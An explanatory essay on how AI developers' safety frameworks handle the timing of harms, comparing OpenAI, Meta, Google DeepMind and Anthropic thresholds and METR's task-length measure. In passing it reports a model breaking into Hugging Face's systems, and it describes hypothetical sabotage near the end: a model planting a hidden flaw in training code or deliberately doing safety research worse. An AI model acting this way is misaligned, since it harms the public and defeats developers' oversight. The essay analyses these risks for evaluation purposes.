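# Time horizons in AI risk evaluation: which threats are tested and which are left out

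## The different time spans in AI risk evaluation

AI risk evaluation means judging what serious harm an AI system could do and how its developer should respond. AI companies carry it out under policies they publish themselves, some laws now require it, and outside organisations run part of the testing. Evaluators have to decide how far ahead to look, how long to watch and when to look again. They seldom write these decisions down, yet the decisions help determine which dangers are tested at all. Existing procedures work well for a model that could help a criminal shut down a power grid next month, but badly for one that, together with a hundred others, leaves people worse at some skill over thirty years.

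The time horizon of an evaluation is the future period within which a harm must occur for the evaluation to count it. People who write about AI also use "horizon" for several other time spans, and for one widely quoted measurement unrelated to when a harm occurs.

### How a threat model leads to a test

A threat model describes how an AI system's abilities or use could lead to a specific harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, traces threat modeling to cybersecurity and national security in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Analysts can start with a catastrophe, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and ask where an AI model would help the attacker, or they can start with what the model can do and project how that could go wrong. A finished threat model specifies the people involved,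 the tasks they would have to complete and the tasks where AI would make a difference.

Developers put threat models into practice through frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies on which severe risks a developer assesses and what it does when a model may pose them. Frontier models are the most capable ones of their day. The first such policy dates from September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and introduced the idea of these policies. Most of the twelve policies contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds, in the version METR surveyed, is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background obtain and use chemical, biological,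 radiological or nuclear weapons. To find out whether a model has reached a threshold, the developer runs a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether the model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm.

Google DeepMind's framework sets out the order of reasoning most plainly. Its staff identify the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, define each threshold as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause harm along such a path, and then test for those capabilities. Anthropic's work on an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is an example of the tests that result from this kind of reasoning. According to METR, Anthropic ran trials of how much the model helped novices, measured how well it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of laboratory-biology questions. These tests all follow from a scenario involving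 a poorly trained person and a pathogen. Anthropic needed a scenario to know what to test for, and a different one would have required different tests.

Much of the selection happens before anyone designs an experiment. The threat models METR found most often were biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA listed manipulation or persuasion as a covered risk. Only Cohere and NVIDIA listed unlawful discrimination, a harm that would mostly build up over many separate decisions.

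Older safety industries state the risk they will accept as a rate per unit of time. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives two examples: American aviation allows failures that would prevent safe flight no more than once in a billion flight-hours, and British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable. A capability threshold instead specifies what a model can do, as a stand-in for how likely and how severe the harm is, without specifying the period over which anyone would use that capability. Any time period in the assessment therefore has to come from the threat model.

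### Six spans that are easy to confuse

Onset speed is how quickly a harm develops once it has begun. An AI agent that breaks into a hospital's network could stop surgery there within hours. If the same hospital uses an AI system to read its X-rays, its radiologists might gradually lose that skill over years.

Latency is the delay between exposure to a cause and the first visible harm. Asbestos, for example, can cause cancer decades after someone inhales it. In AI, a coding model might write a security flaw into a popular program, and six years might pass before a thief found it. The theft itself could take an afternoon, so a harm with a long latency can still have a fast onset. Some delay is normal for AI models. Ziosi and colleagues point out that developers often assess a model early in its life, while many of the serious harms emerge only after other firms have built it into products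 and those products are widely used.

The period of accumulation is the time over which small effects add up to a serious one, called a cumulative harm. Some risk taxonomies draw a related line between "decisive" and "accumulative" risks. Accumulation differs from latency in that the cause is still at work. Suppose each new model makes a certain kind of fraud 5% more common than the previous model did, and each evaluation measures only marginal risk, the risk that one model adds to what already exists. No single increase looks alarming, but after fifteen releases the fraud has doubled. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic and warn that shifting baselines can conceal it.

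The observation window is the period during which an evaluation collects data. It depends on the evaluator and not necessarily on the harm. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR launches about 1,000 runs of an AI agent for its standard software tests, which in theory finish in about a day. Broken infrastructure, restarts and checks for cheating stretch the whole process to at least one or two weeks.

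The review interval is the time between one risk assessment and the next. Nine of the twelve policies in METR's survey covered when or how often to evaluate models, typically before deployment, during training and after deployment. Whether an interval is short depends on how fast the models change. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. At that pace, an outside reviewer who checked every six months would find two new models each time.

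The last time span is the time until a capability arrives, which forecasters try to predict. In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best AI agents would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. Less than two months later, a new model had already reached an estimated 12 hours, and Cotra raised the year-end prediction to more than 100 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Such forecasts estimate when an ability will arrive, and any harm from it may occur at a different time.

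Harm can appear many years after a capability arrives. For example, a capability might arrive in one year, take two more years to spread through an industry and then have a latency of eight years, so the first visible harm would come in year eleven. An evaluator with a five-year time horizon would leave that harm out, even though a forecaster could truthfully call the capability imminent.

### METR's task-completion horizon

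The 24 and 100 hours in Cotra's forecast are lengths of work. They come from a measure that METR also calls a time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced it in March 2025, and it is now one of the best-known measures in AI.

METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It then gives each task to an AI agent six times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a human needs. The human working time at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% task-completion time horizon. In the 2025 paper, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

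METR says that a time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can act alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. However, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for an AI hardly changes between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

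The measure has too few tasks at the upper end. In May 2026 METR marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its existing task set. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November, added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Cotra doubts whether the idea of a time horizon applies at all to work that lasts months, since people nearly always split such work into shorter pieces.

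In the study of risk, the task-completion horizon belongs with capability forecasts. An agent that can finish longer tasks can carry out more of the steps in a threat model, so some dangers may come sooner as the horizon rises. But the horizon does not measure how long a harm takes to appear. A model with a 100-hour horizon could complete a break-in and do the damage in one afternoon, while a model with a ten-minute horizon could contribute to a harm that appears only after a hundred million people have consulted it every day for twenty years.

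### Fast, soon and irreversible

People tend to call a risk "urgent" when they imagine it as near, sudden and permanent. These properties can occur separately, as four hypothetical cases show.

| Case | When it begins | How fast it develops | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI-assisted attack takes a country's card payments offline, and engineers restore them from backups | This year | Hours | Yes |
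| Speakers of a small language switch to chatbots that work well only in large languages, and the last fluent speakers die | This year | Decades | No |
| A flaw that a coding model left in a chemical plant's control software goes unnoticed, then causes a fatal explosion | In fifteen years | Seconds | No |
| Engineers who trained with AI assistants reach senior posts and gradually stop catching design errors, until retraining restores the skill | In fifteen years | Years | Yes |

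These examples include all four combinations of any two of the three properties, so an evaluator can't infer one property from another with certainty. For instance, the explosion is delayed but sudden, and the loss of the language is slow but permanent.

Industry guidance tends to treat speed and irreversibility as one property. The Frontier Model Forum says safety frameworks are especially valuable for risks with four features: the model adds to existing risk, the harm is severe and large in scale, the path to it is credible, and the risk has "velocity and irreversibility". The forum describes the last feature as impacts that "could be instantaneous or potentially irreversible once triggered", and OpenAI's framework similarly requires a tracked harm to be immediate or beyond remedy. Read literally, the "or" includes a slow, permanent harm if it is severe enough. But the forum's stated reason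 for including this feature is that such risks usually lack adequate warning signs, so developers may have no time to react. That reason applies to the explosion but not to the dying language, which gives decades of warning.

There is a sensible argument for focusing on fast harms: people can respond to a slow harm as they see it happening, so a test before release adds less. This argument holds for the engineers in the last row, if somebody keeps track of their mistakes. It is weaker for the language, because people have to respond while there are still speakers left to teach it. It barely applies to the chemical plant, which shows no sign of trouble for fifteen years.

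### Cutoffs and discounting

An evaluator can give distant harms less weight than near ones by using a cutoff or by discounting. A cutoff counts harms up to a certain date in full and gives later harms no weight. Discounting reduces the weight a little for each year until the harm occurs. At an annual rate *r*, a harm *t* years away has a weight of 1/(1 + *r*)^*t*.

With a five-year cutoff, a harm in year 50 has no weight. With a 3% discount rate it has a weight of 1/1.03^50, or about 0.23. The two methods can also rank the same pair of dangers in opposite order. Take one that would kill 1,000 people in year 4 and another that would kill a million in year 50. Under the cutoff the first counts as 1,000 deaths and the second as none. Under 3% discounting they count as about 890 and 228,000. Even at 7%, a steep rate, the later disaster still counts as some 34,000. (Whether anyone should discount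 deaths at all is an old dispute in ethics and economics. Those who refuse to would give the year-50 disaster its full weight, which puts them further still from the cutoff.)

The stronger defence of a cutoff is that evaluators repeat their work. If they look five years ahead every year, they will assess the harms of year 50 in year 45, when they will know far more about them. The usual defence is that nobody can say anything useful about year 50. That may well be right for many AI harms, but it is a reason to assign them a low or very uncertain probability rather than zero.

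The strength of this defence depends on when the causes of the harm begin. An evaluator who first considers a harm in year 45 has lost nothing if the harm is an attack using a model built in year 49. But if the harm results from habits that people started to form in year 1, those habits will have built up for 44 years before the evaluator considers it.

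## OpenAI's rule that tracked harms be immediate or beyond remedy

In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI considers how quickly people would feel a harm and whether anyone could repair it. A danger that is both slow and repairable can't get a capability threshold, so the framework excludes some slow harms without setting a cutoff year.

In the current version of its framework, version 2 of 15 April 2025, OpenAI sorts dangerous abilities into Tracked Categories and Research Categories. The three Tracked Categories are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). For each one, OpenAI maintains a threat model, tests covered models before release, and sets two thresholds. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs them during development.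 OpenAI studies the Research Categories, which include a model's ability to copy itself and its ability to underperform deliberately in tests, but has not yet set thresholds for them.

Including a danger in the Tracked Categories can affect what OpenAI builds. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI found early evidence that another model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it meant to release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Dangers outside the Tracked Categories have no threshold that could trigger such a response.

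### The five criteria

OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk from it meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** The path ends in the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or in hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
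- **Net new:** Nobody could bring about the same outcome without frontier AI, at that scale, at that cost or with those attackers. (OpenAI gives the tools of 2021 as an example of the baseline.)
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** Once the outcome occurs, people feel the severe harms immediately, or the harms are "inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate".

A risk has to meet all five conditions, but it can meet the last by being either immediate or beyond remedy. The last condition therefore excludes only harms that are both slow and repairable. Of the four hypothetical cases compared earlier, it excludes only the one in which engineers gradually stop catching design errors. The loss of a language meets the last condition because it is permanent, but it would fail the severity condition because it kills nobody and costs far less than hundreds of billions of dollars.

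OpenAI uses "instantaneous" to describe how soon people feel the harm once the outcome has occurred, not how long after the model's release the outcome occurs. If a terrorist group spent four years making a pathogen with a model's help, the resulting epidemic could still meet the criterion. The rule therefore sets no time horizon for tracked harms.

The word "irremediable" matters most for AI self-improvement. OpenAI describes this risk as "potentially irremediable" because AI capabilities could accelerate quickly in a way that is hard to track. The word "potentially" suggests that OpenAI doesn't require proof that a remedy is impossible. One sign that a model has reached the Critical threshold is that OpenAI makes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. This could happen without any single moment of damage.

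### Where the rule came from

OpenAI credits Meta in a footnote as a partial source of the criteria. Meta (2025) had listed four criteria in its Frontier AI Framework ten weeks earlier: plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI adopted the last criterion almost word for word. It replaced "catastrophic", which Meta defined without numbers, with "severe" and the figures above. It also made measurability a separate criterion, whereas Meta had asked, as part of plausibility, for a threat scenario that its staff could simulate. Meta said it wanted criteria it could put into practice and that its approach would let it concentrate on the most urgent catastrophes, which it took to be cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

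Meta announced a revised framework on 8 April 2026 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The new *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* keeps all four criteria from the 2025 version, including this rule. It adds that some catastrophic harms may not meet the criteria, for example because they "unfold gradually" or are partly remediable. Meta says it deals with these through other safety processes. As the rule is worded, a gradual harm should fail only if people can also repair it. Meta's explanation gives the two properties as separate examples, so the company may be applying the rule more strictly than it is written.

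The same document also covers two dangers that can develop more slowly. The first, which Meta carried over from the 2025 version, is a catastrophe made up of large financial losses from fraud and scams on a massive scale. One example is "pig butchering", in which a scammer befriends someone, often over weeks or months, and then talks them into a fake investment. Meta is willing here to add up the losses of many separate victims. The second danger, new in this version, is that people lose control of AI systems. Meta says it may be impossible to foresee which harms would follow or when, so it looks for an earlier failure, such as losing the ability to test a model before release or monitor it in use. An evaluator can look for such a failure now even if the harm would come decades later.

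OpenAI is also revising its framework, but it has announced nothing about the five criteria. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, the company said it would change the framework to bring together its safeguards for training and release, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. When OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, its *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 update.

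### How persuasion left the framework

OpenAI (2023) tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy in the first version of its framework, a beta from December 2023. It reasoned that strong persuasion is normally rare because it takes a lot of human work, such as long personal conversations or a polished podcast, and that a model could make it almost free.

OpenAI defined four levels of persuasiveness. At "Low", a model's writing was about as persuasive as a low-quality article, and at "Medium" it matched an ordinary opinion piece from a reputable newspaper. A "High" model could match someone who could change opinion across a whole country. A "Critical" model could persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI would release only models that scored Medium or below after safeguards, so a model's persuasiveness could in principle have delayed its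 release.

OpenAI dropped the persuasion category in Version 2 and did not move it to the Research Categories. It said that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level" and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would instead rely on its published rules for model behavior, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI would no longer assess models for persuasion risk before releasing them.

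OpenAI does not say which criterion persuasion fails. Severity is a natural guess, because the sentence about the criteria also refers to the definition of severe harm, and a propaganda campaign might change an election without killing thousands of people or destroying hundreds of billions of dollars. It could also be measurability. A safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn thought it reasonable to handle persuasion through terms of service, partly because it is hard to evaluate before release. Novelty seems the least likely, because OpenAI argued in 2023 that AI would make persuasion much cheaper, and a lower cost counts as "net new".

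In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz found only one technical explanation for leaving out persuasion, which was the rule that tracked harms be instantaneous or irremediable. That is an inference, but he based a good objection on it. People whom a model has persuaded may no longer want to undo the damage, so persuasion could weaken the response that was supposed to make it repairable. Mowshowitz still saw some sense in the rule, because he thought people's ability to deal with a harm after it starts was a good reason to leave it out.

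Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several research institutes, told Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake at a time when language models were becoming more persuasive. Google DeepMind does track harmful manipulation, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for legal compliance, lists risk tiers for it.

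### A loss of $20 a year

Suppose a billion people use an AI assistant for everyday advice, and slightly bad advice about repairs and purchases makes each of them waste $20 a year. They buy parts that don't fit and appliances that soon break. After ten years the total is

1,000,000,000 × $20 × 10 = $200 billion,

which is enough to count as hundreds of billions. (The assistant may save the same people more than $20 in other ways, but OpenAI defines severe harm by the damage alone.) The table compares this loss with a cyberattack that does the same amount of damage in a week.

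| Criterion | Cyberattack costing $200 billion in a week | Bad advice costing a billion people $20 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Yes |
| Measurable | Yes, with hacking tests | Barely, before release |
| Severe | Yes | Yes, if OpenAI adds up ten years |
| Net new | Yes, if nobody could do it without frontier AI | Doubtful |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes | Probably not |

Whether the damage counts as severe depends on the period over which it is added up, and OpenAI's definition doesn't give one. In any one year the damage is $20 billion, a tenth of the $200 billion minimum. If OpenAI replaced its model every six months, each model would account for $10 billion. If losses are discounted at 3% a year, with each year's loss counted at its end, ten years of losses are worth about $171 billion today, and the total passes $200 billion only in the thirteenth year.

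Measuring the loss is harder. Test questions about household repairs would show how often the assistant is wrong, but not what its mistakes cost. Researchers could instead give the assistant to one group of people, withhold it from another and compare how much money each group wastes. If that amount has a standard deviation of $2,000 a year across people, an 80% chance of detecting a $20 difference at the usual 5% significance level would require about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (2,000/20)² ≈ 157,000 people in each group for a full year. A company with a billion users could run that trial, but only after releasing the assistant.

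Whether this harm is new is a matter of judgement. OpenAI could reasonably say it isn't, because people have always wasted money on bad advice from relatives and shop assistants. But no earlier adviser held private conversations with a billion people. Part of the criterion also refers to a "threat actor", and this example has no attacker.

Whether this harm meets the last criterion depends on what counts as the outcome. Each $20 loss is immediate but trivial, while the severe harm is the total, which takes a decade to build up. That total could also be remedied, because OpenAI could correct the advice in any of those years and could even refund everyone, although this would cost $200 billion.

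The example therefore probably fails the rule about speed and remedy, but even without that rule, it would not enter the framework unless OpenAI had a test it could run before release. Meta's treatment of scams suggests that small, scattered losses do not by themselves keep a harm out of a framework. A scam has a perpetrator, and an evaluator can test whether a model can do the perpetrator's work.

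### The case for putting fast harms first

OpenAI does not argue for its rule at any length. The best argument available to it has five premises:

1. Nobody has time to correct a fast harm once it starts, so protection has to be in place beforehand.
2. Slow harms give warning.
3. Society can respond to slow harms through laws, courts, schools and better products.
4. Companies can run only so many tests.
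5. Very capable AI may arrive soon, and a sudden catastrophe could come before the slow harms have built up.

If this is right, companies should use their pre-release tests for fast harms and leave slower ones to other people or to later years.

**Time to correct.** The events of 2026 have strengthened this premise since OpenAI wrote the rule. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI expanded the automated monitoring of its models in training. It aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Safeguards that work this quickly have to be in place before an emergency.

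But a slow harm can also leave too little time. Let *w* be the time until somebody notices the harm, *c* the time a correction takes and *h* the time until the damage is permanent. A response that starts only when the harm is noticed comes too late if *w* + *c* > *h*. Suppose the radiologists gradually lose the skill of reading X-rays, and a hospital system notices in year 12. It needs ten years to train a new generation, but the last specialists who could teach them retire in year 20. The correction would be complete in year 22, two years too late. Whether a response comes in time depends on its speed relative to the speed of the harm, and OpenAI's criterion directly mentions only the speed of the harm.

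Slow harms give warning if somebody is measuring the right thing. A user who wastes $20 a year won't notice, and if nearly everyone uses AI assistants, there may be no group left to compare them with. Harms that appear long after their cause may give no warning. The assumption that slow harms give warning works best for those that show up clearly in figures governments already collect, such as deaths or unemployment.

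**Society's response.** OpenAI's first reason for dropping persuasion relies on this premise, which is partly right. One company can't repair a country's news media, and a law that covers every developer will often do more than a test at one of them. But a society may find out what to change only after change has become difficult. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a new technology but can't foresee its effects. By the time they see the effects, industries and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive.

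Collingridge's dilemma is an argument against waiting for slow harms to appear, and also against relying on tests before release, when people know least about those harms. Collingridge had little faith in better forecasts and recommended choices that people could still reverse after they had learned more. With AI, a hospital could keep some radiologists practiced at reading scans without the software, or a government could sign contracts it can leave. A developer can't do these things for them, but it can collect the evidence they would need to decide when to act.

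Safety work is expensive, so OpenAI has to set priorities. It estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors. In 2025 it had already turned to automated tests, checked by slower expert studies, because it was releasing models more often. However, a priority list could still include slow harms lower down, whereas the criteria exclude them from the Tracked Categories altogether. Work on slow harms would also compete only partly with existing tests for resources. A study of household spending needs economists and survey data, not the biologists who test for pathogens, although the money might come from the same budget.

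Forecasters, including Cotra, have had to move their predictions earlier during 2026, so the possibility that very capable AI will arrive soon deserves weight. A catastrophe in the next few years could make the harms of year 30 irrelevant, and much better AI might help to repair them. Even so, these possibilities only reduce the weight of later harms. If there is a 70% chance that events will make the $200 billion loss irrelevant, the expected loss is still $60 billion. Slow harms may also arrive sooner, because faster progress may lead people to adopt AI faster. A dependence that would have taken thirty years to form might then take five.

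On balance, the argument is a good reason to test for fast harms first and devote more resources to them before release, but it does little to justify having no threshold for slow ones. OpenAI's framework no longer sets a level of persuasiveness at which the company would hold a model back. It relies instead on policies and investigations that mostly take effect after release.

### Slow harms that become permanent

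The word "irremediable" could answer much of this criticism. A slow harm that becomes entrenched eventually has no feasible remedy, so it meets the criterion if the word is read literally. The radiologists' case would then qualify if the consequences were severe enough. So would persuasion that destroyed people's willingness to resist it, which means that Mowshowitz's objection to the rule also describes a harm the rule would cover.

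The rule is difficult to apply because whether a harm can be remedied depends on when the evaluator judges it. In year 1 the hospitals can still change course easily, so an evaluator judging then will call the harm remediable and leave it out. In year 20 the same evaluator would call it irremediable, but it would be too late to add a safeguard before release. OpenAI's phrase "once realized" supports a better reading, in which the evaluator imagines that the harm has already occurred and asks whether anyone could then remedy it. This requires a forecast of how dependent people will have become, and Collingridge's dilemma applies fully to that forecast.

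Whether a harm can be remedied also depends on who would have to remedy it. OpenAI can quickly withdraw its own model, but it can't bring back retired specialists or make other developers withdraw theirs. OpenAI doesn't say whether a harm counts as remediable whenever some government could repair it with enough money and determination, or only when people are likely to repair it in practice. Very few slow harms would qualify for tracking under the first reading, and many more would under the second.

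OpenAI's treatment of self-improvement is the best evidence that it would accept a generous reading of "irremediable". It tracks self-improvement, which might take months, because the result could be beyond remedy. That process is still rapid, though, and OpenAI can measure it in its own laboratories. A slow harm spread across a whole society would count as irremediable under the same reading, but OpenAI would still require a test that tracks it closely.

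### Looking for risks that are not on the list

All five criteria apply to risks that someone has already thought of. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed comparison of company frameworks so far, looked at how companies find risks that no one has thought of yet. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI scored highest on risk identification, with 32% against a median of 16%. It also scored highest on coverage of known risks, with 63%, largely because it divides the dangers of autonomous AI into several distinct abilities.

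Scores were far lower for commitments to look for kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified, with all twelve companies, including OpenAI, scoring between 0% and 10%. Stelling and colleagues also found that OpenAI and Meta stood out for publishing criteria for inclusion, but that neither explains why the categories it leaves out fail to meet them, which matches the missing explanation for persuasion.

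These scores apply to written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it publishes. The researchers also describe their standard as an aspiration that a young field could hardly be expected to meet. OpenAI's low score for unknown risks is still informative, because the company once had a written commitment to look for them. In 2023 it promised a continual search for "unknown unknowns". A dedicated team was to watch for new categories of catastrophic risk, monitor misuse and report monthly to senior staff and the board. Any team at the company could propose a change to the framework.

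Version 2 no longer contains that search. OpenAI now describes a "holistic risk assessment" that draws on its own research and on outside experts, and says it will review the Tracked Categories "periodically" or when it learns something significant. Mowshowitz objected that this means revising the framework only once an unknown risk has become known. That may be good enough for a new kind of cyberattack, since victims tend to report break-ins. But people are unlikely to report losing $20 a year, so OpenAI would learn of that harm only if someone had looked for it.

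## Google DeepMind and Anthropic on slow and delayed harms

Google DeepMind has kept the kind of threshold that OpenAI gave up when it stopped tracking persuasion. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026) lists harmful manipulation as a severe form of model misuse, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. Google expects this harm to develop more slowly, so it accepts less demanding protection against it but still tracks the danger. Anthropic has no threshold for manipulation, but it has one for AI systems that could act now in ways that make a catastrophe more likely years later.

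### Google's threshold for manipulation

Google calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches the manipulation level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts over its interactions with people, and severe harm could reasonably follow. Google sets no maximum length for those interactions, so influence that takes fifty conversations could count. It labels the threshold exploratory because research on manipulation as a severe risk has just begun.

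A model that reaches the threshold needs two kinds of protection. Deployment safeguards limit what users can do with the model, and Google applies the same safeguard process to manipulation, weapons and cyberattacks. Security measures stop people from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards and keep using the model indefinitely. Google recommends a minimum level of security for each threshold, using a scale from the American research organisation RAND.

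For manipulation, Google recommends security level 2+, which is RAND's second level with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups, such as background checks and staff who can respond to a break-in at any hour. Google argues against security that would hold back innovation much more, because the harm has a "lower velocity" and social defences are viable.

Two hypothetical thefts illustrate the reasoning. In the first, a group steals a model that helps it spread a pathogen, and people start dying within weeks. In the second, a group steals a model to run a propaganda campaign that needs two years to work. In that time, journalists could expose the campaign, social media companies could delete the accounts and schools could teach pupils to recognise the tricks. Each defence would reduce the damage, so preventing the second theft is worth less than preventing the first.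 These defences are only examples, as Google doesn't name the ones it has in mind.

The weak point in this argument is that a company can correct or withdraw a model it runs itself, but not a stolen copy. The two years therefore help only if the defences improve faster than the campaign does. The campaign also targets the people who would have to organise those defences. Mowshowitz made much the same objection to OpenAI's rule.

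In practice, the slowness has had no visible effect on the level that Google recommends:

| Threshold | Recommended security level | Google's main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ | Some of these weapons are hard to defend against, but the people a model would help most are unlikely to be expert thieves |
| Cyberattacks | 2+ | States might want the model, but automated defences and social adaptation could limit the damage |
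| Harmful manipulation | 2+ | The harm is slower, and social defences are viable |
| Acceleration of AI research | 3 | A theft could have long-lasting effects on society's ability to govern AI |
| Full automation of AI research | 4 | A thief could reach much more powerful capabilities in a short time |

Google moved weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation to security level 2+ together in version 3.1. It kept weapons at that level because it thought the likely thieves were not skilled enough to justify more security, a reason unrelated to how slowly the harm develops. Slowness may still be why manipulation did not go to level 3, but the published levels don't show that slow harms get weaker security than fast ones.

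The wording of the threshold probably excludes more slow harms than the argument about velocity does. Suppose an assistant's tendency to agree with its users leads one in 10,000 of them to stop taking a medicine they need each year. With a billion users, that is 100,000 people. Google defines misuse as harm by "threat actors", and nobody in this example is trying to hurt anyone. It would also be hard to call the effect systematic when so small a share of users stop taking their medicine because of it.

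Version 3.1 also introduced a lower tier, called Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. Google has set these levels for weapons and for a model's ability to evade human oversight, but not yet for manipulation, so a model that is moderately capable of manipulation reaches no threshold. Google says it may add more levels later.

### Lasting damage from automated AI research

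Google recommends stronger security for models that can do AI research, partly because of how long the damage would last. The lower of its two thresholds applies once a model has helped make AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. Google recommends security level 3 for such a model because, it says, a theft could significantly affect society's ability to adapt to powerful AI and govern it, possibly with "long-lasting consequences". It recommends level 4 for a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost, and gives speed as the reason.

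Level 3 is probably based less on duration than on the risk that a thief could use a model that speeds up AI research to develop other dangerous capabilities. The theft could therefore add to every other risk on the list. Google also argues against a higher level because the acceleration would come from many models built into a company's working methods, and a thief would get only the weights.

Still, Google doesn't apply the same thinking to manipulation, where it considers only velocity. If a three-year propaganda campaign persuaded voters to abolish their country's independent courts, rebuilding them might take decades. Those long-lasting consequences would count in favour of expensive security, even though the campaign's low velocity would count against it.

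### Anthropic's sabotage threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) deals with "catastrophic risk", defined as the risk of the most severe potential harms from advanced AI. Its examples are existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". The definition sets no threshold for deaths or financial losses and no time limit, so a harm that took forty years to develop could meet it. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

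Two of the policy's four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, and a third concerns automated research. The fourth concerns misaligned AI systems (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings. A system reaches this fourth threshold if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has a moderate ability to act on its own and conceal things. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the system could commit sabotage that substantially and irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

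For example, an AI company might let a model write much of the code that trains its successors, and the model might insert a flaw that makes every later model hide dangerous goals. Nobody is hurt for the next ten years, and then one of the later models takes over a weapons system. Anthropic's threshold covers this case because it depends on the rise in the odds of harm, and the odds rise on the day the model inserts the flaw. Evaluators can test now whether the model is able and inclined to insert such flaws and whether the company's monitoring would catch them.

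Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 gives the example of sabotage that increases the odds of a global catastrophe by a proportion of 50% or more. If the odds were 2%, they would rise to at least 3%. Because the added risk is half of the original risk, Anthropic reasons that the expected harm from the sabotage is about half as large as that from the catastrophes themselves.

Anthropic also says that irreversible sabotage would generally be sabotage that nobody notices. OpenAI, by contrast, considers a harm beyond remedy if no feasible repair exists. An engineer might need an hour to fix the flaw in the training code. The flaw becomes irreversible only because no engineer knows about it, so better monitoring could make the same act reversible.

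### When no single act is decisive

The flaw in the training code is one decisive act, but sabotage could also consist of many small ones. Suppose a model works on 100 safety research projects and does each slightly worse than it could. If each project raises the odds of a catastrophe by only a relative 0.5%, the total increase is 1.005^100 − 1, or about 65%, which is more than Anthropic's example of 50%.

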